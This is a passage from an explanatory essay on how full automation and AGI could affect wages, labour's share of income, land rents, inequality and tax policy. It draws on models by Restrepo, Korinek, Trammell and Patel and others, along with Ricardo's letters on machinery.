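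Those thresholds depend on very high investment. In the long run, people in the model save 56 percent of what they produce, whereas Jones and Tonetti assume that investment takes 20 percent of GDP. With less saving, slower automation would be enough to make wages collapse. The thresholds also depend on firms always being able to build more machines. When Korinek and Suh added a resource in fixed supply, such as minerals, and gave its owners 10 percent of income, wages peaked after about ten years even in the business-as-usual scenario, and labor was no longer scarce after 25 years.

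A government could try to prevent the collapse by limiting automation. In the baseline AGI scenario, the limits that maximise wage growth take effect in year 14, and wages then keep growing. The economy loses little output at first, but eventually loses almost all of the output it could have produced.

### Room in the remaining jobs

Even a very valuable task may not employ many people. In the extreme 2030 scenario, the occupations that AI doesn't affect grow quickly, but not enough to employ everyone who leaves cognitive work. Of every 100 people in the labour force in mid-2026, about 60 have cognitive jobs, 36 have other jobs and four are unemployed. By 2030, cognitive jobs have fallen by 13 to 47, other jobs have risen by five to 41, and 12 people are unemployed. If AI eventually did all cognitive work, the other occupations would have to grow to more than two and a half times their mid-2026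 size to keep unemployment at four in 100.

Lower pay could keep more people in work. Korinek and colleagues reran the extreme scenario with cognitive wages that adjust immediately. Unemployment stays near 3 percent, but cognitive wages end up 42 percent lower than they would be without AI. Most people keep their old occupation and earn much less in it, as the handloom weavers did. When wages adjust very slowly, 24 percent of cognitive workers are unemployed, while those who keep their jobs earn slightly more than they would without AI.

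The large gains for other workers also depend on how few people can move into their jobs. The model's equations imply that if everyone could move freely between the two groups, they would all earn the same wage, about 7 percent more than without AI. So most of the 34 percent gain for electricians and care assistants exists because displaced office workers can't easily switch to those jobs. Retraining would help the displaced workers but reduce the gains of people already in those jobs.

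Past job moves suggest many would struggle to switch. Among unemployed Americans who found work, 28 percent of former sales and office workers took a job outside the cognitive occupations, but only 10 percent of former managers and professionals did. Those who change occupation also tend to take the largest pay cuts, according to studies that Korinek and colleagues cite. Their model leaves these losses out, because workers who switch earn the same as everyone else in the new group from the start.

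Pay also depends on how much skill the remaining tasks need. Korinek and colleagues cite David Autor and Neil Thompson, who argue that automating the simpler tasks in an occupation raises its pay, because the remaining work needs more expertise, and that automating the expert tasks lowers it. In the chair workshop, the last human job would pay well if it was making difficult joints, but badly if it was greeting customers.

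Korinek and Suh reach a harsher result when they let workers differ in skill. Each worker can do tasks only up to a certain difficulty. Once machines pass that level, the worker competes with them and earns no more than it would cost to use a machine instead. If machines can never do some tasks, a shrinking group of highly skilled people can still do them, and their pay can keep rising without limit. Everyone else eventually falls out of that group, and the people with the most valuable training lose the most when they do.

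## Wages when machines can do every task

In Korinek and Suh's model, the most skilled people can earn more and more as long as machines never learn some of their tasks, but full automation leaves no such tasks. Ricardo and McCulloch's letters of June 1821 end with the case of full automation.

McCulloch had asked Ricardo to imagine a manufacturer whose workers made 100,000 yards of cotton, of which 10,000 were profit. The manufacturer then builds an everlasting machine that makes only those 10,000 yards. McCulloch thought this could never happen, because the fall in output would raise the price of cotton, and nobody builds a machine that makes goods more expensive. Ricardo answered on 30 June that the price might rise for a while, but the workers would still suffer. He added that if machinery could do all the work, "there would be no demand for labour", and only a capitalist who could "buy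 or hire a machine" would be entitled to consume anything.

Until then, Ricardo had argued that machines harmed workers by reducing what the country produced. McCulloch never accepted this. As Ishii shows, he insisted in his own *Principles* that machines always increase output, and for most machines he was right. But Ricardo's remark about machines that do all the work doesn't depend on output falling, because such machines could produce plenty of goods without creating any demand for labour.

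### Pay when compute can replace anyone

Ricardo's conclusion needs one correction, because employers will still hire anyone who costs less than a machine. In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) works out what such a worker would earn.

The premises of his model are that machines become able to do every kind of valuable work with a finite amount of compute, and that the economy's stock of compute grows without limit. Compute includes the energy and equipment that machines need for physical work. A job may require so much compute that nobody ever gives it to a machine, even though a machine could do it.

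Restrepo divides work into bottleneck and supplementary tasks. A bottleneck task must expand, or become ever more valuable, if output is to keep growing. His examples include producing food and energy, maintaining infrastructure and advancing science. The amount of supplementary work can stay fixed while the rest of the economy grows, without causing its price to rise indefinitely. He suggests that arts and crafts, hospitality, customer support and perhaps academic economics may be supplementary.

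Machines eventually take on every bottleneck task, though people may do some of the same work. Suppose only people maintained power stations. As the economy grew, the value of an hour of maintenance would rise until it exceeded the value of the compute needed to do it. Firms would then start using machines for it. They may never automate supplementary work, because its value stays within bounds.

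A small economy that makes only chairs illustrates the effect on wages. Each chair takes an hour of designing and an hour of assembling, and each of the 100 workers can do either task. Without machines, they make 50 chairs an hour, and each worker earns half a chair an hour. Then machines learn both tasks. Designing a chair takes them one unit of compute and assembling it takes four, so a chair made entirely by machines takes five units.

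Once compute is plentiful, people do best to assemble. Each hour a person spends assembling saves four units of compute, which is enough to make four-fifths of a chair. All 100 people together therefore add 80 chairs an hour, however much compute there is:

chairs an hour = (units of compute + 4 × 100 people) / 5

| Units of compute | Chairs an hour | Pay, in chairs an hour | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
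| 0 | 50 | 0.5 | 100% |
| 600 | 200 | 0.8 | 40% |
| 9,600 | 2,000 | 0.8 | 4% |
| 99,600 | 20,000 | 0.8 | 0.4% |

When machines can do every task, total output is the sum of what compute produces and what people produce, so extra compute raises output without making an hour of human work more valuable. In earlier models, production required both machines and people, so adding machines could raise the value of each person's work.

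Four units of compute can do one person's work and cost 0.8 of a chair, so pay can't rise above this machine replacement cost. Pay doesn't fall to zero either, because hiring a person frees those four units to make something else. An employer who offered less than 0.8 would lose workers to one who offered slightly more. The labour share tends to zero because total pay stays at 80 chairs while output keeps growing.

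The same kind of cap applies to wages for supplementary work. If replacing a musician for an hour would take ten units of compute, enough to make two chairs, no audience will pay more than two chairs for an hour's playing. The musician may keep the work permanently, but only because it pays less than that. Restrepo therefore thinks supplementary work could offer stable jobs without rising wages.

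Pay can still grow if technology improves. Restrepo extends the model to let machines do scientific research, which makes everything else in the economy, including people, more productive. For example, if compute grows by 20 percent a year and each advance makes the next one moderately harder, technology might improve by 10 percent a year. Wages would grow by about 10 percent a year and output by about 30 percent, so workers' share of income would shrink towards zero even as their pay rose quickly.

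### How much compute would outweigh people

Drawing on a 2023 estimate, Restrepo puts the world's computing capacity at about 10^21 operations a second. He puts a human brain's capacity at 10^16 to 10^18. On those figures, all the world's computers could match only 1,000 to 100,000 brains. Compute would have to grow by a factor of 80,000 to 8 million to match eight billion people, and labour's share of income could then be at most half. Compute would have to grow about a hundredfold again to push labour's share below 1 percent.

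How soon compute matches eight billion brains depends on its growth rate. If it multiplies by 2.6 each year, which is Epoch AI's figure, it would do so between about 2035 and 2040, counting from 2023. By Restrepo's figures, capacity grew a thousandfold from 1980 to 2007, or about 29 percent a year. At that rate, it would take between 44 and 62 years.

These dates are only illustrative, because a machine may need far more or far fewer operations than a brain to do the same job, and computers use much of their capacity for things no worker ever did. But the dates show that reaching the model's end state would take far more compute than exists now, even if machines learn the last task soon.

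### Objections to the model

In *Discussion*, a commentary on Restrepo's paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) doubt that compute will keep growing so easily. Microprocessor performance per dollar improved by 48 percent a year between 1994 and 2004, but by only 8 percent a year between 2008 and 2013. Once efficiency stops improving, doubling the amount of compute doubles the cost. They also cite an estimate that, for many tasks computer vision can already do, people would stay cheaper for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year.

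This objection concerns the speed of the change, not its direction. Better software has made up for much of the slowdown in hardware. By Thompson and colleagues' figures, it improved language models between 2014 and 2023 as much as a 22,000-fold increase in compute would have. The price of a given level of AI ability has also been falling much faster than by half each year, at least for language models at the lowest prices on offer. If both trends ended, people would keep many jobs that machines could do, but at a higher cost than people.

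A more serious objection, from Thompson and colleagues, is that workers might lose by moving from today's economy to full automation. Restrepo proves that people's total pay under full automation is higher than in an economy with no automation at all, but today's economy is already partly automated. In the chair economy, suppose machines can only design. With plenty of compute, designs cost almost nothing, all 100 people assemble, and each earns one chair an hour. Once machines can also assemble, pay falls by a fifth to 0.8 chairs an hour, which is still more than the half chair people earned before there were machines.

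Restrepo finds the same drop in his own model. When software limits the pace of automation, a group of workers stops being scarce once machines can do every task its members can do, and its pay falls at once to the cost of having machines do the same work. When a shortage of compute limits the pace, pay changes more smoothly, because firms automate each task only once compute is cheap enough.

Thompson and colleagues also question the assumption that doubling compute and labour doubles output. The assumption could fail if production needs a scarce mineral, like the rare earth in Caselli and Manning's example. And as people get richer, they shift their spending towards health care, entertainment and education, and towards goods that are valuable partly because other people can't have them, rather than buying twice as much of everything.

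### What comparative advantage guarantees

Many economists answer fears about full automation with the principle of comparative advantage, which Ricardo made famous in his work on foreign trade. Two parties can both gain if each does the work it is best at relative to its other work, even if one is better at everything. In the chair economy, people still do some of the assembling, although machines could do all of it, because that is where their labor saves the most compute.

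Noahpinion's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, a repost of a 2024 essay by the economist Noah Smith, gives an example in which a certain amount of compute can provide either an hour's medical appointment worth $1,000 or an hour of electrical engineering worth $2,000. A human doctor's appointment is worth $200. The compute should still go to engineering and the appointment to the human doctor, because the compute would produce $1,000 less value in medicine.

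The example also shows what limits the doctor's pay. Nobody will pay more than $200 for the appointment. Suppose compute then becomes so plentiful that the compute needed for an appointment is worth only $500 in engineering. Machines start seeing patients at that price. A human appointment is worth a fifth as much, so the doctor may still have work but can charge at most $100, half the previous limit.

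Noahpinion expects the opposite, because a richer society would want more from AI and bid up the value of compute. In Restrepo's basic model, the value of a unit of compute stays constant, because an extra unit makes a fifth of a chair whether the economy is producing 200 chairs or 20,000. That value rises only if technology makes each unit more productive, as in his version with automated science.

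Restrepo also explains why machines don't leave whole fields to people, by comparing machines to a very large country that trades with a small one. The small country can't supply enough of either good, so the large country makes both, and its costs set the prices. The textbook account of trade, in which each country specialises, doesn't hold in this case.

Trade does secure a kind of minimum for wages. Suppose 100 typical people left to found a town without AI. Each could make half a chair an hour, as they did before machines. If wages elsewhere were lower than that, people would leave for such a town, so wages can't stay lower. Restrepo therefore concludes that total pay must be at least as high as before automation, a result close to Caselli and Manning's.

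But the minimum applies to workers' total pay, and a person with a single skill can fall far below it. It also doesn't guarantee workers a share in growth, since the wage in the chair economy stays at 0.8 while output grows a hundredfold. As a reader commented on *AGI will not make labor worthless*, comparative advantage determines who should do which task, "not what anyone gets paid". The 100 people also need land for their town.

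### When machines compete for land

In the table above, total output rises a hundredfold between the second row and the last, while a worker's pay buys the same number of chairs. Workers may still be worse off, because people also need things that machines can't make more of, and land is the clearest case.

Suppose an economy has 200 plots of land and people spend a fifth of all income renting them. The price of machine-made goods doesn't change.

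| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Total income a week | £10,000 | £1,000,000 |
| Spent on land | £2,000 | £200,000 |
| Rent of one plot | £10 | £1,000 |
| One worker's pay | £100 | £100 |
| Land the worker can rent with a fifth of that pay | 2 plots | 0.02 of a plot |

The worker can now afford one hundredth as much land. For somebody who spends a fifth of their pay on land and the rest on machine-made goods, the cost of living has risen about two and a half times, so their real wage has fallen by 60 percent. If growing one person's food took a tenth of a plot, that land would have cost £1 a week before and would cost £100 now, which is the worker's entire pay.

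Higher wages would let workers buy as much land as before only if they kept up with total income. If pay rose tenfold while total income rose a hundredfold, a worker could buy ten times as many chairs but only a tenth as much land. The share of income spent on land might not stay at a fifth. It would rise if land and machine-made goods were gross complements, and fall if machines made it possible to grow food or house people on much less land.

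Who owns the land matters a great deal. Restrepo accepts that his result about wages can fail when land is scarce, but replies that people own land as well as their labour, and that wages and rents together would still rise. A worker who owned two plots could live on one and let the other for £1,000 a week, while a tenant would have only the £100.

Ricardo saw that a machine could compete with workers for what the land produces. In his chapter on machinery, he imagined a farm with a hundred men. If the food for fifty of them could feed horses instead, and the horses produced more after allowing for the cost of buying them, the farmer would replace those fifty men. The farm might produce more than before, but the men would be poorer unless it produced enough to support both them and the horses.

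Senior gave a numerical example of a similar case in 1830. Twenty farm workers grow enough food for 26 men, so the other six can work for the farmer's comfort. Five horses can do the work of ten men but eat as much as eight. With the horses, the farm needs only ten men, and the food left after feeding the horses is enough for 18 men instead of 26. Eight men now work for the farmer's comfort instead of six, so he is better off, but there is no food for the remaining eight of the original 26.

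Senior thought something like this was happening in Ireland. Landlords who had let 500 acres to fifty families, each growing just enough to live on, could turn the land into a single farm with ten families and ten horses. The farm might feed only thirty families, but it paid far more rent. He expected the distress to be temporary, because the people who had lost their land would soon be producing something else. He also limited the danger to "animated machines", meaning horses and cattle, because steam engines don't consume food. Data centres don't consume food either, but they use land, electricity and water, and a field covered with solar panels to power one can't also grow wheat.

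The horses that Leontief compared with human workers kept their comparative advantage in pulling things, but once there were motor vehicles, their work was no longer worth the resources needed to keep them. Noahpinion argues that their food mattered less than the city land used for stables and the time people spent looking after them, which now had better uses.

In *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, Barnett (2025) starts from a standard formula in which output depends on technology, labour, capital and land. If AI systems can do everything people do, building more of them is like adding workers. Suppose land earns a fifth of income, and labour (people and AI together) and capital both grow a hundredfold. Wages then fall by 60 percent if technology does not improve. To prevent any fall, technology would have to make the whole economy about two and a half times as productive.

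Barnett expects technological progress to raise wages faster than added AI lowers them at first, perhaps for many years. But this can't continue for ever, he argues, because growth of even 1 percent a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. When progress slows, adding more AI will push wages down. Starvation puts a floor under wages in an economy of people, as in Samuelson's defence of Ricardo, but with AI the only floor is the cost of keeping a machine running.

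Barnett guesses that wages have about a one in three chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100. He didn't derive these estimates from the formula. They cover only wages, and he expects that people could still live well on dividends, benefits or charity. The argument that land and energy will eventually limit wages is much stronger than the case for any particular date. Restrepo expects AI to increase the supply of usable land and energy too, which could delay the fall in wages for a long time.

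Noah Smith concludes on his blog Noahpinion that comparative advantage can protect people only if something limits AI without limiting them. A shortage of chips does this because people don't need chips to live or work, but a shortage of energy or land would limit both. He therefore favours laws that limit how much energy and land data centres can use.

### Work that people want other people to do

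All of this assumes that buyers don't care whether a person or a machine did the work, but for some work they do. *What remains scarce after AGI* (2026), an interview with the economists Alex Imas and Phil Trammell, raises the possibility that work in the "relational sector", where the human relationship is part of what the customer buys, will still be scarce. Thompson and colleagues give the example of athletes, whose struggle is the reason people watch.

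Restrepo thinks such preferences may be weaker than they look. He imagines an AI therapist that matches the best in the world, knows the patient perfectly, is always available and never tires, and asks whether anyone would still insist on a human. He also asks who would refuse a sick child better treatment because it lacked the human touch. His argument is persuasive where people want a result, such as getting well, but much less so in sport, because a machine's victory would not be a human one however much compute it used.

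If machines can't supply what customers want, there is no machine replacement cost to cap pay, so even a small share of spending could support high wages. Suppose total income is £100, of which workers receive £60. If total income then rises to £10,000 and people spend 5 percent of it on human-made services, workers receive £500, more than eight times as much as before. But they can afford only about a twelfth as much land, because their share of income has fallen from 60 percent to 5 percent.

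No one knows whether owners of machines would spend 0.1, 5 or 20 percent of their income this way. The money might also go to only a few people, since millions can watch the same footballer. *On comparative advantage and AGI* again uses the example of horses, which people still keep, mostly for entertainment, but in far smaller numbers than when horses worked. Care, teaching and companionship would employ more people, because each carer or companion can attend to only a few others at a time.

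Pleasant work may also pay badly. Thompson and colleagues suggest that as people's basic needs are met, more of them will look for fulfilment in work. If many people with other income want to paint or teach for its own sake, they will accept low pay, and people who depend on their wages will have to compete with them.

Trust can keep people employed in work that machines do just as well. A client may want an adviser who can be sued or disgraced, and a patient may not believe a machine's diagnosis. But if customers see machines make fewer mistakes each year, and the machines' owners or insurers pay for the rest, the extra amount that customers will pay for a person should shrink.

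Governments can also reserve work for people, for example by requiring a human judge in court or a human inspector to approve a building. Unlike trust, such a law doesn't weaken as machines improve. But if a machine could inspect a house for £5 and the law requires a person who charges £100, buyers pay an extra £95 to keep the inspector employed. Many people would think the extra cost of human judges fair, because it keeps a human responsible. Extending such laws to most jobs would sacrifice most of the cheap goods that automation offers, and firms in countries without these laws would undercut those that had to obey them.

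### When labour income survives

In *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, Edhan and Hellman (2026) look for conditions under which people still earn a significant income as automation nears completion. In their model, machines take over a growing share of tasks, while AI makes people more productive in the rest. Near full automation, labour income is roughly the product of three things: the share of tasks that still need people, a measure of how much AI helps people with those tasks, and a term that depends on the amounts of capital, AI and human labour in the economy.

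If the share of tasks that need people falls from 10 percent to 1 percent, the other two terms must together grow tenfold to keep labour income the same. Labour income holds up if they continue to offset the decline as the share approaches zero, but collapses if they fall further and further behind.

Building more AI can raise or lower labour income. It makes the economy larger, which raises the value of the tasks that only people do, but it also replaces people, more easily the more alike AI and human labour are. In the model, more AI raises labour income if the elasticity of substitution between the two is below 1 divided by capital's share of income, and lowers it if the elasticity is above that threshold. If capital earns a third of income, the threshold is 3. For machines that could do everything a person does, the elasticity would be far higher.

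Edhan and Hellman also ask how many jobs would be left. They assume that a job needs a person as long as any one of its main tasks does. For a job whose ten main tasks are drawn at random from all the tasks in the economy, the model gives these results.

| Tasks that machines do | Jobs that still need a person |
|---|---|
| 50% | 99.9% |
| 90% | 65% |
| 99% | 9.6% |
| 99.9% | 1.0% |

Most jobs last until very late and then disappear quickly. Towards the end, jobs and labour income both shrink in proportion to the remaining tasks, so average pay in the surviving jobs can hold steady or rise while total labour income falls to zero. Pay statistics for people in work would then look reassuring while employment collapsed. The job numbers in the table are probably too high, because an employer with ten people who each have one task left could combine those tasks into a single job.

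The "breakaway" in the title is the point at which the savings of those who own capital and AI can fund automation on their own. Suppose new machines and the upkeep of old ones cost £18 a year. Owners earn £50 and save 30 percent of it, or £15, so the other £3 has to come from workers' savings. If automation then raises the owners' income to £60, they save the full £18. Breakaway can happen even if total income falls a little, as long as enough of it shifts to owners. After that, automation no longer needs workers' savings, so falling wages don't slow it.

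Breakaway can happen without full automation and while most people still have jobs. The hopeful result about labour income, however, applies to near-full automation, not full automation. In Edhan and Hellman's formula, labour income is zero once no task needs a person, because the model leaves out people who compete with machines for the same task. Restrepo's model includes them, and they earn what it would cost to replace them with machines.

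### Cheap goods without a return of jobs

The price part of the price-compensation mechanism can still work under full automation. If machines in the chair economy come to need half as much compute for design, a chair takes 4.5 units instead of 5, and competition lowers its price. An hour of an assembler's work still saves four units, which now buy 0.89 of a chair instead of 0.8, so the worker gains as a buyer, as Say and McCulloch expected.

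The result is different if the improvement is in assembling. Suppose machines come to need 1.5 units for assembling instead of four. The price of a chair falls by half, to 2.5 units, but an hour of assembling is now worth 1.5 units, so the worker's pay buys 0.6 of a chair, which is less than before even though chairs are cheaper.

The lower price doesn't bring work back in either case. When buyers respond by ordering more chairs, the workshop rents more compute, and an hour of a person's work is worth no more than before. D'Orlando argues in *Technological Unemployment in the Era of AI* that compensation theory always assumed, usually implicitly, that machines could never replace people completely. One of his definitions of "full unemployment" is that no firm will hire anyone at a wage above subsistence. By that definition, an economy could have full unemployment and a positive wage, if the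 wage bought plenty of chairs but too little food to live on.

Twelve days before Ricardo wrote that only capitalists could consume in such an economy, he had seemed to tell McCulloch the opposite. He wrote that if "Almighty power" gave the country ready-made steam engines that worked without human labour, no class would be injured, and "it would be far otherwise". He was imagining engines given to everybody, whereas the engines in the later letter belong to whoever can buy or hire them.

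## Income when wages no longer distribute it

Lower prices don't help somebody with no income, although cheap machine-made goods make it less expensive for others to support them. A person without wages can get income from capital, such as shares, from land, or from transfers, such as pensions, benefits and gifts. Governments can also provide services such as health care free of charge.

The price-compensation mechanism was supposed to give displaced workers an income without anybody deciding that they should have one, because employers would find it profitable to hire them. Markets have always needed courts and contracts, but workers needed to own nothing except their ability to work. The other sources of income depend on owning property, which many people don't, or on political decisions to give people money or services.

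In theory, insurance could do the same job. *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications* (Korinek and Stiglitz, 2019) describes an ideal economy in which everyone can insure against a new technology before anyone knows who will lose from it. The chair-makers would then receive a payout when the machine arrived. Real insurance markets fall far short of this, so Korinek and Stiglitz conclude that making everyone better off generally requires redistribution.

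### When more capital stops raising wages

Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that inequality tends to grow until a war or some other shock interrupts it, because rich people save more of their income and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel argue in *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025) that this will be true in the future, though it was probably wrong about the past.

Saving by the rich used to raise the wages of people who had saved nothing, because extra equipment made workers more valuable. It also lowered the return on capital, and both effects limited the inequality that saving caused. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital has not easily replaced labour, at least in the United States. Under full automation, however, adding machines need not raise anyone's pay or lower the return on existing machines.

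Suppose one family has £10 million, a second has £1 million and a third has nothing, and wealth earns 10 percent a year. The first family spends a tenth of its return and the second spends half. After 30 years, the first has about £133 million, the second has £4.3 million and the third still has nothing. The ratio between the first two has grown from ten to one to about 31 to one.

Economists often measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same and 1 if one person has everything. By Trammell and Patel's figures, it is 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth, and about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or are in debt. If all income came from capital and everyone held the same mix of assets, the income Gini would rise to about 0.75. The highest income Gini on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

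But people hold different mixes of assets. The richest 1 percent of Americans own 54 percent of the publicly traded shares that households hold, and the poorer half own 1 percent. Housing makes up about half of that poorer group's wealth, and Trammell and Patel expect it to gain little from automation. Most of a typical house's value comes from the building and its neighbourhood rather than the land itself. The price of the median American house would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana.

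Poor countries would lose their main way of catching up with rich ones. For about 75 years they have grown faster on average, because importing equipment and know-how made their underused workers much more productive. If production no longer needed workers, each country's income per person would depend mostly on how much capital it already had. Oil and minerals could help a few countries, but natural resources earn only about 5 percent of world income, and foreigners own many of the resources in poor countries.

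The argument assumes that governments will keep enforcing property claims of any size and that people, not AI systems, will still own most of the capital. *Dos Capital*, a reply to the essay, lists both among that essay's unstated assumptions. If either is wrong, owning shares may not protect anybody.

### Who pays a tax on capital

Trammell and Patel conclude that a global tax on capital, with higher rates for the rich, is essentially the only way to stop inequality from becoming extreme. The economist Brian Albrecht disagrees in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (Economic Forces, 2026).

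Albrecht doubts that labour's share will fall to zero. Unless machines are perfect substitutes for people, that would require capital to keep growing relative to labour for ever, so new machines would always have to earn enough to attract investors. Fast progress makes that harder because it makes last year's machines obsolete. If AI hardware loses 30 percent of its value a year and savers want a 3 percent return, a new machine has to earn more than 33 percent of its price each year, however many machines already exist. Once returns fall to that level, capital stops growing relative to labour, perhaps when it receives 70 or 80 percent of income.

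In that case, a tax on capital may fall on workers. In the earlier corn example, the farmer borrows 50 sacks of seed at 10 percent interest, repays 55 out of a harvest of 100 and has 45 left for wages. If the government takes half of all interest and savers still insist on 10 percent after tax, the farmer has to pay them 20 percent, which leaves only 40 sacks for wages. The five sacks the tax raises all come out of wages. If farmers respond by using less capital, output falls too, and workers lose more than the tax raises. Albrecht argues that a worldwide agreement wouldn't prevent this, because savers can avoid the tax by spending their money instead of investing it.

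Owners would bear part of the tax if they kept saving despite a somewhat lower return, as they do in Moll and colleagues' model. Albrecht's objection also holds only if wages are large enough to bear the tax. If workers earn £60 of an economy's £100, a tax that raises £20 could come entirely out of their pay. If they earn £5, at most £5 of the tax can come from their pay, and the rest falls on owners or slows growth, a drawback Trammell and Patel accept.

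The objection is therefore strong at today's labour share and still matters at 20 or 30 percent. The case for the tax is strongest when wages are a few percent of income. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, a follow-up to Trammell and Patel's essay, argues that a labour share stuck below 5 percent would have much the same consequences as a share of zero.

### A smaller share of a much larger economy

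If the economy grows fast enough, workers may need little redistribution even when their share falls a long way. The economist Alex Tabarrok makes this case in Marginal Revolution's *How Much Redistribution Will AI Require?* (2026). Without AI, Tabarrok assumes, output per person would grow by 2 percent a year and labour would receive 60 percent of it. If AI raises annual growth to g, workers as a group earn the same after ten years as they would have without AI when their share is:

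60% × (1.02 / (1 + g))^10

| Annual growth with AI | Output after ten years (without AI = 1) | Break-even labour share |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5% | 1.16 | 52% |
| 5% | 1.34 | 45% |
| 10% | 2.13 | 28% |
| 15% | 3.32 | 18% |

If labour's share of GDP stays above the break-even share, workers gain in total without any transfer. If it falls below, they need a transfer equal to the difference between the two shares to break even. In Tabarrok's most dramatic case, the economy grows by 10 percent a year and labour's share falls to 22.9 percent, so a transfer of 5.3 percent of GDP is enough. In a pessimistic case, growth is only 2.1 percent and labour's share falls to 56.6 percent. Workers then need a transfer of 2.7 percent of GDP, about half as much, although labour's share has hardly fallen.

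If wages disappear, the transfer has to equal the whole break-even share. At 10 percent growth, that is 28 percent of GDP after ten years and 13 percent after twenty. At 5 percent growth, it is 45 percent after ten years. American governments now collect about 25 percent of GDP in taxes for all purposes. The transfer needed is therefore modest if the labour share is near or above the break-even level, but it can be enormous if the share falls to zero before the economy has grown very large.

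Many economists expect much slower growth. In a survey described in Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026), economists and AI experts predicted that if AI progressed extremely rapidly by 2030, economic growth would be 3.5 percent a year by 2050 and the richest tenth of Americans would own 80 percent of the wealth. At that growth rate, workers would need a transfer once their share of income fell below about 52 percent.

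Total pay also doesn't show how much some workers lose. In the extreme scenario for 2030, total pay hardly changes, but Korinek and colleagues estimate that making up the losses in office and professional work would cost about 9 percent of GDP. They argue that governments have never compensated people for technological change on that scale. Tabarrok (2026), in *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie*, replies that American unemployment benefits reached about 2.5 percent of GDP in 2020 and that Britain once paid slave owners roughly 5 percent of GDP for abolition. Both are well below 9 percent, and the British compensation was a single payment to people with property and influence.

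Tabarrok would also replace some taxes on wages with taxes on consumption. When labour's share is 45 percent, owners pay about 55 pence of each pound of the new tax, so workers gain 55 pence for every pound of the old tax that the government removes. This works well while wages are large, but a person with no wages pays no wage tax and gains nothing from a cut in it.

### Taxes without wages

Governments would need money for transfers just as one of their main sources of revenue was shrinking. Rich countries rely heavily on taxing wages and usually tax capital income at lower rates. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) assumes a federal tax rate of about 15 percent on America's extra capital income from AI, compared with an average of 25.9 percent on all income of the richest fifth of households. In one of its scenarios,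 AI adds a percentage point a year to productivity growth for 30 years, and the richest fifth receive all the gains. Federal debt ends up lower than it would have been by 94 percent of GDP if the gains are a mixture of wages and capital income, but by only 49 percent if they are all capital income.

ITIF (2026) is less worried about tax revenue. It calculates that, because the economy would still be growing, labour's share of income would have to fall sharply from 57 percent before American tax revenue dropped below its current level of about $4.7 trillion. But a government that has to support many people who have no wages would need more than that.

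Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, calculate the most that a tax on wages could raise as a fraction of output:

s / (1 + εs)

Here s is the labour share and ε (epsilon) is the percentage by which people work more when they keep 1 percent more of their pay. If ε is 0.5, a tax on wages can raise at most 46 percent of output when the labour share is 60 percent, 26 percent when it is 30 percent, and 5 percent when it is 5 percent. Below a labour share of about 29 percent, a tax on wages alone could not raise the 25 percent of GDP that American governments collect today.

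While people still do most of the consuming, Korinek and Lockwood would rely mainly on taxing consumption, because a constant tax on spending doesn't discourage saving. Suppose a person can spend £100 now or lend it at 10 percent and spend £110 next year. With a 25 percent sales tax, the money buys £80 of goods now or £88 next year, so waiting still brings 10 percent more. With a 50 percent tax on interest instead, the person can spend £100 now or £105 next year, so waiting brings only 5 percent more. The sales tax also applies to existing fortunes when their owners spend them.

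To raise 25 percent of GDP from consumption alone, the United States would need a tax of about 37.5 percent, which would give people more reason to evade it or do things for themselves. Trammell and Patel add that a flat consumption tax, with the revenue shared equally, would still let capital ownership become ever more concentrated.

The same reasoning applies to taxes on AI. A tax on the tokens or robot services that households buy is a tax on consumption, but a tax on the compute or robots that firms use in production discourages investment by making machines more expensive. Korinek and Lockwood would therefore tax machines only if consumption taxes fell short. A tax on land doesn't reduce the supply of land, and landlords can't move it abroad to avoid the tax. But the tax can't raise more than the total rent. If natural resources earn only about 5 percent of income, taxing that rent can't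 fund a large transfer, though the limit is higher if city land counts and would rise if automation made land scarcer.

Consumption taxes would also raise too little revenue if people consumed only a small share of output. Korinek and Lockwood consider a scenario in which AI systems, or a few owners who already have everything they want, put nearly all output to uses that sales taxes don't cover, such as building more machines. The government would then have to tax capital itself, and taxing it more now would leave less to tax later.

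Suppose £1,000 of machines grows to £1,200 in a year. In the simplest version of the model, the best tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, about 4 percent. That raises £48 and leaves £1,152 to grow. If people are less willing to wait for consumption, the best rate is about 11 percent, which raises £132 and leaves £1,068. If the machines keep growing at the same rate before tax, the lower tax raises more money each year from the fifteenth year on.

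A country that raises its tax on capital when others don't may also drive capital away. Trammell and Patel describe two countries that start with equal capital. One raises its tax, and investors put all their new money into the other. The low-tax country has twice as much capital as the high-tax one after around a decade if the return is 5 percent, but in less than a year if it is 100 percent, which automation might make possible.

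### Basic income and shared capital

A universal basic income pays everyone a regular sum whether or not they work. Hogg (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI firms to Fund Universal Income* that Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, thinks one could be necessary if AI permanently reduces the demand for labour. Amodei suggests funding it by taxing AI companies or raising capital gains tax.

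The main objection to paying everyone an income is the cost. According to Dynan and colleagues, paying every American $15,000 a year would cost more than $5 trillion, nearly as much as the federal government spends on everything except defence and interest. Replacing existing benefits with these payments would reduce the bill but leave many poor households worse off, because more of the money would go to people who now receive little. A much larger economy could afford the payments more easily, but a government could still cut them in any year's budget.

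Governments could share out capital instead. At a return of 5 percent, a person would need $300,000 of shares to receive the same $15,000 a year. One way is through a sovereign wealth fund, which holds investments on the public's behalf. In June 2026 the American senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to create one. The fund would receive the proceeds of a one-time 50 percent tax on the stock of the biggest AI companies, according to PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Would Require AI Firms to Yield Half Ownership to Public* (2026). It would pay dividends and finance housing and other public needs, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026).

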